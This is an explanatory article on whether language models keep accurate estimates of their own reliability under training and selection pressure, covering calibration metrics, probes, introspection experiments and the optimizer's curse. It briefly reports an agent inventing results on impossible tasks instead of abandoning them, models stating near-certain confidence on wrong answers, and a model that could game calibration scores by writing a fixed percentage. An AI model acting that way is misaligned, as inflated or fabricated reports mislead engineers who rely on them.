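# Can AI systems keep an accurate estimate of their own reliability under sustained optimisation pressure?

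## What it means for a system to know how reliable it is

Many AI systems produce both an answer and an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A language model is a program that learns to predict text and then uses that skill to answer questions, write software or operate a computer. It may write the estimate as a percentage, or an engineer may compute it from numbers inside the model. Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts by 1950, and AI researchers still use one of their measures. Language models raise the further question of whether the estimate stays accurate under *optimisation pressure*, which is any repeated adjustment or selection towards a higher score, whether in training, in choosing among candidate outputs, or while a system works on a task.

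When a coding model writes a fix for a software fault and puts the chance that it works at about 90%, an engineer must decide whether to merge the fix unread or spend an hour reviewing it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with AI agents, which are models that act in steps and use tools such as a file editor. The estimate for a fault in a login service was 72% before coding began, 78% midway, and 92% for the finished patch. An agent told to look for bugs still gave 85%, but the patch failed. Across 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of sizeable changes to existing software, reviewing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked.

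If reviewing a patch takes one hour and merging a broken one wastes five, merging without review saves time on average only when the chance of failure is below one in five. An engineer who believes the 92% will merge the patch unread, while one who knows that about a third of such patches work will read every line. The same risk applies to security, where developers may rely on a model's confidence when deciding whether to trust its code, according to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026).

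### Calibration and discrimination

The engineer needs the percentage to match how often patches work and to be higher for good patches than for bad ones. A system can have either property without the other.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecaster who always reports the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

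The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into M groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The *Brier score*, the meteorologists' measure, needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

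$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

Discrimination has its own measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half:

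$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

Here c⁺ is the confidence in the right answer and c⁻ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. All the answers fall into one group, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so the ECE is 0.20. The Brier score averages (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the 70 right answers and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives 0.25. A forecaster who gave 50% confidence to every answer would get the same Brier score. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied on confidence.

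Suppose an engineer notices the overconfidence and changes the confidence on every answer to 70%. This is *recalibration*, which means rescaling confidence after the fact to fit observed accuracy, without changing how the answers rank by confidence. ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score drops to 0.21. AUROC stays at 0.5, so the confidence scores still don't help find the 30 wrong answers.

Another model is also right 70 times out of 100, but it gives half its answers 90% confidence (45 of those 50 are right) and the other half 50% (25 are right). It is perfectly calibrated too, and a reviewer with little time can start with the answers it gave 50%.

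| Confidence on 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All relabelled 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Half at 90%, half at 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| The same halves, at 100% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that inflating every confidence by the same amount does not change AUROC, as the bottom row illustrates. The Brier column combines both properties. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a reduction for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a remainder that depends only on the overall success rate. With 70% right, the remainder is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Uniform overconfidence adds 0.04, and the sorting model's separation subtracts 0.04.

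Real systems come close to the relabelled row. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 971 Python tasks, of which the model solved 35.6%. After recalibration, a confidence score computed from the model's output probabilities had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. Its Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 that a constant forecast of 35.6% would have had. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, recalibration reduced the ECE of the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers from 0.42 to 0.01, on estimates whose AUROC was 0.58.

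ECE also depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while Sarfati and colleagues used ten intervals of equal width. Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which of two methods scores better, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little.

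### Three forms of estimate

All these measures need a confidence number to work on, and a language model offers several.

*Token confidence* is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Both numbers describe a particular wording, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. When asked for the capital of France, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which lowers the token confidence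 of each even though they give the same answer.

Token confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757.

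*Stated confidence* is a model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Anyone can ask for it without access to the model's internals. Because it is ordinary text, the model can write it out of habit. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. In one batch of 123 such answers, the average stated confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Across the six laboratories' models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more.

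A *probe* is a small predictor trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers collect a few thousand answers, mark each as right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the mark, leaving the model unchanged. On the Python tasks where token confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, Mammen and colleagues' best probe reached 0.784. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. For example, a probe might learn which kinds of question are hard for everybody and predict success well without detecting any self-assessment by the model.

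The three disagree about the same answer partly because each captures only some of the information inside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) decoded activations just before the answer and concluded that token confidence and stated confidence are both "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation". A companion study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), found that stated confidence draws on an evaluation of the answer that token probabilities do not fully explain.

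A model's stated confidence can lose information about its reliability in two ways, which need different remedies. Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Its stated confidence and a probe ranked the forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), but the stated confidence was too high. Forecasts given at 93% came true 70% of the time, and expected calibration error was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. Recalibration can correct much of this error. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models for which recalibration can do little, because they report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Probes reach AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions, so these models contain a useful signal that their stated confidence doesn't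 reflect.

Some researchers measure *output consistency*, which is how concentrated a model's answers are when they ask it the same question many times, instead of relying on the model's own report. Output consistency can also differ from stated confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues increased the randomness of their forecaster's sampling, the share of its answers that agreed with its most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%.

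A good estimate does not guarantee sensible conduct either. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 64 computer tasks that they had altered to make legitimate completion impossible. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it abandoned only 26 of those for the right reason and without inventing a result.

### How training makes a language model

Developers build a language model in stages that place different demands on it. In *pretraining*, they train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights to give higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. *Fine-tuning* continues the same kind of training on a much smaller collection of good examples, such as questions with well-written answers or worked solutions from a stronger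 model.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from its own outputs instead of fixed examples. The model, called the *policy* at this stage, receives a reward for each output, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. When the goal is to please people, human raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a *reward model* to predict the raters' preferences. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the raters, which is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to each question and rewards each relative to the group, so a right answer counts for more on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

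The post-training method can affect how well a model's confidence predicts its success. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of maths problems. They measured token confidence before the model had written any reasoning, and tested how well it separated the problems the model would solve from those it would fail. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model and 0.526 after fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions. It was 0.644 after distillation, in which the stronger model gives token-by-token guidance on the student's own attempts, and 0.320 after RLVR. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the model tended to start with more confidence on the problems it went on to fail.

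Two of the four test sets were small sets of competition problems, and confidence measured from a single token is a crude measure. Still, the largest set showed the same reversal. The reversal was gone by the end of the solution, when the RLVR model's confidence was the most useful of the three for picking out good solutions.

### Where pressure acts, and what "maintain" asks for

Ordinary training optimises a model's answers. RLVR in its basic form gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model was 55% or 99% confident in it, so nothing in the reward constrains the model's estimate of its own reliability. But the estimate comes from the same weights as the answers, so it changes as training updates those weights.

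Optimisation pressure can also come from choosing among a system's outputs, without changing its weights. For example, a system can sample many solutions and keep the one with the highest estimated chance of being correct. When the estimates are imperfect, the highest one tends to be too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, taking the fine-tuned model's most confident solution gave 47.2% accuracy, while a majority vote over the same samples, which ignored confidence, gave 59.8%.

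Finally, developers can train the estimate itself. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, had a model write its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded the confidence tokens separately. On five maths benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128. Such training can improve an estimate, but it can also teach a model to score well without estimating its reliability any better. In the example above, a model that learned to write "70%" after every answer would do very well on ECE. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

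A system maintains an accurate estimate only if the estimate stays accurate throughout optimisation. Accuracy at one point is weak evidence of accuracy at the next. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked several confidence scores through ten passes over a fine-tuning dataset. Between one pass and the next, a measure of how well confidence identifies the answers to reject fell by as much as 0.290, on a scale where 0 is a random ordering and 1 is a perfect one. Ma and colleagues found that average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% under RLVR. A correction fitted at the start, such as reading 90% as 70%, is of little use once the model reports 98% for nearly everything.

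A metric can also improve when the model's answers get better but its estimate of their reliability does not. Ma and colleagues note that ECE may fall simply because accuracy rises. If training raises the accuracy of the model that gives every answer 90% confidence from 70% to 85%, its ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.05, even though its confidence has not changed and its AUROC is still 0.5.

An estimate that is accurate at the end of training can also become inaccurate later, because the questions can change while the model stays the same. This is *distribution shift*, a change between the cases on which an estimate was fitted and those on which it is used. When Sarfati and colleagues moved their forecaster to questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.587, and the probe's ECE roughly tripled, to 0.140.

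## Where a language model's confidence comes from

How well a model's confidence estimate holds up when the model or its questions change depends on what the estimate is based on. A system might report 80% on a medical question because it has usually done well on medical questions, or because it gives one answer a much higher probability than the others. These two methods can produce the same number on familiar questions but very different numbers on unfamiliar ones.

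In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made an early attempt to measure how well language models can evaluate their own answers. They used pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and studied two estimates, which they called P(True) and P(IK).

### Judging an answer and judging a question

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has already written being true. The researchers show the model the question again with that answer as a proposal, ask whether the proposal is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability of (A). Probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer, because the model judges one proposal at a time.

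With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For the third president of the United States, the five might be James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, which shows how much the answers disagree. The gain was clear for short answers and smaller for long ones such as programs.

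Self-evaluation improved with model size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap widened as models grew. But larger models' mistakes were also harder to catch. Models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer, and the model gives it before answering. To make training data, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They added a new output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the target from the question alone. They trained one version on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version was trained on the maths word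 problems in the last row.

| Questions put to the 52-billion-parameter model | AUROC, trivia training | Brier, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
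| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The estimate's ranking of questions carried over to new tasks better than its probabilities did. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained estimate had an excellent AUROC, but its Brier score was more than four times that of an estimate trained on arithmetic. On story completion, the trivia-trained estimate was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always giving 50%. Broader training improved the ranking of the unseen word problems, but made the estimate overconfident on them where it had been underconfident.

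P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Misleading hints to maths problems partly distorted it.

To test whether P(IK) reflects the particular model or only how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining text. They selected the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore reflected the particular model to some extent, but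 the averages differed by only about six points on the questions where this matters most.

### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Four years later, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what this kind of training teaches. They had ten open-weight models predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from topics kept out of training.

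The models chose an option directly, without reasoning first, so the researchers could read the probability of each option exactly. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They defined output consistency as

$$C = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where M is the number of options and H(p) is the *entropy* of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread. C is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

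The team then trained a probe and a small set of extra weights inside the network to predict accuracy. The network could no longer answer questions with the extra weights switched on, so the original model still answered the questions and the modified version predicted accuracy.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). The trained probe reached a correlation of 0.73 on held-out topics, and the estimate improved for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a written number to read the models' confidence, because the comparison changed this and the training together.

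The probe learned different things in different subjects. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted accuracy on arithmetic had a correlation of 0.99 with true accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with true accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency. Although the training target was accuracy in both cases, the medical estimate mostly followed how concentrated the model's answers were.

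Yax and colleagues attribute this to the distance between training and test questions. Their held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas a held-out medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. Predictors trained on arithmetic switched to following output consistency when tested on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the closer the estimate was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a moderate correlation of 0.49.

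Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy as long as a model is consistent mainly when it is right, but it fails when the model reliably picks the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 97% and each of three other options 1%. Its output consistency is 0.88, and its accuracy on the question is 97% if B is correct and 1% if B is wrong. An estimate that follows consistency is equally high in both cases. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was high where accuracy was near 100%, but also on many questions where accuracy was near zero. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, though its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

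The researchers compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge because it measures a property of the model's current state. Accuracy tracking is more like the knowledge of an outsider who has watched the model answer questions on a topic. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and generalised to every dataset, while accuracy tracking appeared later and worked mainly on questions similar to the training questions. When the team moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, consistency tracking remained and accuracy tracking largely disappeared. This makes it unlikely that the probe was only copying the output probabilities, which the network computes at the end.

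A model may have learned a common misconception as firmly as a fact. The concentration of its answers would then not distinguish the two, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the inside. Their experiments cannot settle this for the strongest systems because they used small models, mostly between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and quantised them (stored the weights at lower precision to save memory). The questions were also all multiple choice, and the models could not work through a problem and find a contradiction before giving an estimate.

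### Recognising a name and recalling a fact

Studies of models' internals have found one mechanism that affects whether a model answers or declines. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few directions, many of which match a recognisable property.

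Some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four entity types. One "unknown" direction responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to an invented player called Wilson Brown. Adding this direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding a "known" direction made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

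The directions came from the pretrained model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining had already produced the recognition signal and that fine-tuning connected it to refusal. The signal also affects recall, since the "unknown" direction reduced the activity of components that normally carry facts about an entity to the point where the model answers.

A model can recognise an entity without being able to recall a particular fact about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) cites an earlier case study in which the "do I know this entity?" mechanism appeared to operate separately from the retrieval of facts. A model could therefore recognise a well-known chemist and begin an answer about her doctoral thesis without having any information about the thesis. The model can use recognition to estimate whether it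 is likely to have a fact without inspecting the fact itself.

### Can a model report on its own internal state?

A model that could inspect its own processing might catch problems it would miss if it relied on its familiarity with a topic. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for this ability with *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations as it read a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He added this pattern to the model's activations while it read a prompt saying that a researcher might inject a thought and asking whether it detected one.

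A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word in any other way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey ran several controls:

- Injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no did not produce more yeses, which counts against a general bias towards agreement.
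- Inviting the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing gave a detection rate of 18%. An urge to mention the injected word therefore does not explain the result.
- Random patterns needed to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to checking an answer. He inserted an unrelated word as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. When he injected the word's concept into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word. Injecting it after the reply had no such effect. The model seems to have compared the word with what it had earlier been preparing to say.

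Other groups have reproduced the detection result. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of injections in the output probabilities of three open models of 32 to 72 billion parameters. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest open models on 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. The models could apparently detect that something was unusual without identifying it. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

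The controls also showed some bias towards yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself were clearly more frequent, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that there is insufficient evidence that language models introspect. By their definition, a model must use information that is not available in its input, and it must represent something *about* its internal state, not merely be affected by it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations exceed a threshold would detect injected changes without meeting the second condition.

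To test what the reports depend on, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both shown the original result, often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. A general sensitivity to odd situations would explain both results.

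Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. In one test about conflicts between a stored fact and a document, a classifier reached 57% accuracy from the names involved, against 48% for Gemma 3 27B. A model can therefore succeed on such tasks without access to its internal states.

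*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected patterns to a two-stage circuit. Features in earlier layers respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". The study also found pairs of opposite patterns that both triggered detection, which a single "say yes" direction could not explain. This makes a simple bias towards yes less likely, but a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance could also be a general anomaly detector. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a later study, still treats the shift towards yes as a confound and notes that such experiments rarely include an independent observer for comparison.

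The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time, whether or not one had occurred. After post-training, which included training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, false alarms fell to zero. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose to 7.3%. Post-training can thus change how much of an internal signal a model reports, even if the signal is still there.

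Experiments have repeatedly shown that models can detect injected patterns, at moderate rates that depend somewhat on the prompt. None of these experiments measured whether a model's reports predict its mistakes. A falsehood that a model has learned confidently may not disturb its processing at all, so a mechanism that responds to disturbances could easily miss it.

### Agreement among sampled answers

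*Semantic entropy* is a way of measuring output consistency by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), following a 2024 method, samples five answers and uses a second language model to compare them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$SE=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the example of a very small Qwen model whose five samples were D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four groups. The paper contrasts this with the model's token probabilities, which put almost all the probability on "D". However, sampling from those probabilities would have produced "D" almost every time, so the two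 measurements probably come from different prompts or sampling settings.

If all five answers agree, semantic entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that entropy tracks correctness only if the training data match the world and the model has fitted them without bias. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same questions. The probes were trained on labelled answers, so they had information that agreement alone does not provide.

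*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer *self-consistent* when it is the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all have the same meaning. According to that study's figures, as cited by Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 for detecting other errors and 0.461 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance.

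Althoubi's own experiments suggest that reasoning makes this problem more common among the errors that remain. He used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. On each of five benchmarks, he sampled eight answers per problem and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning made matches more likely for both models on all five benchmarks. On 500 maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger one.

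Part of that rise could have come from comparing different problems, since a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes and those may be on harder problems. So Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems where both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning still raised the probability in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

Agreement was still a good signal overall. On the maths problems, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. On the other four benchmarks, the figures were 0.869 and 0.805. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, but more of the remaining mistakes looked like reliable answers.

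Low AUROCs on multiple-choice tests need a separate correction, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy a and random guessing succeeds at rate c, Althoubi estimates the share of questions it can really answer as K = (a − c)/(1 − c). The best possible AUROC is then

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

The first term covers right answers that reflect knowledge, which a perfect signal always ranks above wrong answers. The second covers lucky guesses, which no signal can rank above wrong answers more often than chance. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, so about half of its right answers were probably guesses. Its agreement AUROC of 0.605 should therefore be compared with a ceiling of 0.735 rather than 1.

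### The length of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Models tend to write more when they struggle with a problem, so a long trace can be a sign that the answer is unreliable, and measuring its length takes no extra work. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that training models to reason made trace length a useful measure of confidence. The effect remained after the study adjusted for problem difficulty and for the tendency of GRPO, a training algorithm, to change answer length. A large part of the effect came from "forking" tokens, points at which the model gives substantial probability to several continuations.

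Althoubi disputes the role of reasoning training. On the 500 maths problems, length predicted correctness about equally well for models with and without reasoning training (average AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.878), and the best result came from a model without it. He attributes the difference between his results and those of the 2025 study to the type of question. The 2025 study used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which answer length varies little. In his data, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice.

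Other signals can predict errors mainly because they track answer length. Counting expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on the maths problems, but this fell to 0.474 when Althoubi controlled for length. Wrong answers contained more expressions of doubt mainly because they were longer.

Trace length is less useful for judging a single answer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the two length distributions overlapped heavily. How uncertainty changes along the trace may add information. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* used features such as the slope of uncertainty to predict correctness for five models, with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

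### What keeps each signal informative

A trained estimate needs recent graded answers from the model it describes, on questions like those the model will face. Althoubi fitted a predictor that combined six signals on one family of models and applied it to others. The predictor usually kept most of its ability to rank answers, but its calibration could fail badly. A predictor fitted on Google's Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, another open family, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3. Further training changes a model less than swapping it for another, but it can still make a record of the model's past successes out of date.

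Token confidence needs to be checked against correctness, because higher confidence can predict a wrong answer. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability on the final answer predicted that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. Althoubi's explanation is that the model has already settled on an answer while reasoning, so the probability measures how firmly it has committed to that answer.

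Agreement between a model's sampled answers reflects the current model even as training changes it, because each new set of samples comes from the latest version. But agreement is a sign of correctness only if wrong answers vary, and reinforcement learning can make a model repeat the same answer more often without making that answer right. Similarly, recognising a name is a sign that the model can answer a question about it only while the model tends to know facts about the names it recognises.

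Trace length is a useful confidence signal only when tasks can require different amounts of work and training preserves the link between length and difficulty. A developer who penalised long answers would weaken the signal even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. When Althoubi moved from the maths problems to the other benchmarks, the AUROC for length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220. In all eight models, this was the largest or nearly the largest drop of any signal.

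Combining signals did not remove these requirements. Althoubi's six-signal predictor had an AUROC 0.012 higher than agreement alone when the results included the benchmark he had fitted it on. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 0.000.

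## How choosing the best-looking option makes estimates too high

When a system chooses the answer with the highest estimate, that estimate can be too high even if the system's estimates are right on average. This is called the optimizer's curse. The chosen answer is probably better than most of the others, but its estimate is also more likely to contain an error that makes it look better than it is.

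### The optimizer's curse

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an agent choosing among n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, which the agent does not know, and an estimate Vᵢ. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that for any given true values the errors average out to zero. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate, and on average that option is worth less than its estimate.

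In a simple case, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is 0 plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picked an option before seeing the estimates, the estimate for that option would average 0. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85, although the option is still worth 0.

The general proof is short. Call the chosen option i\* and the truly best option j. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out as a chain of two inequalities:

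$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_j\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i\*. Noise does not affect which option is j, so the last term averages zero. The first term, the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its choice, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise can change which option the agent chooses.

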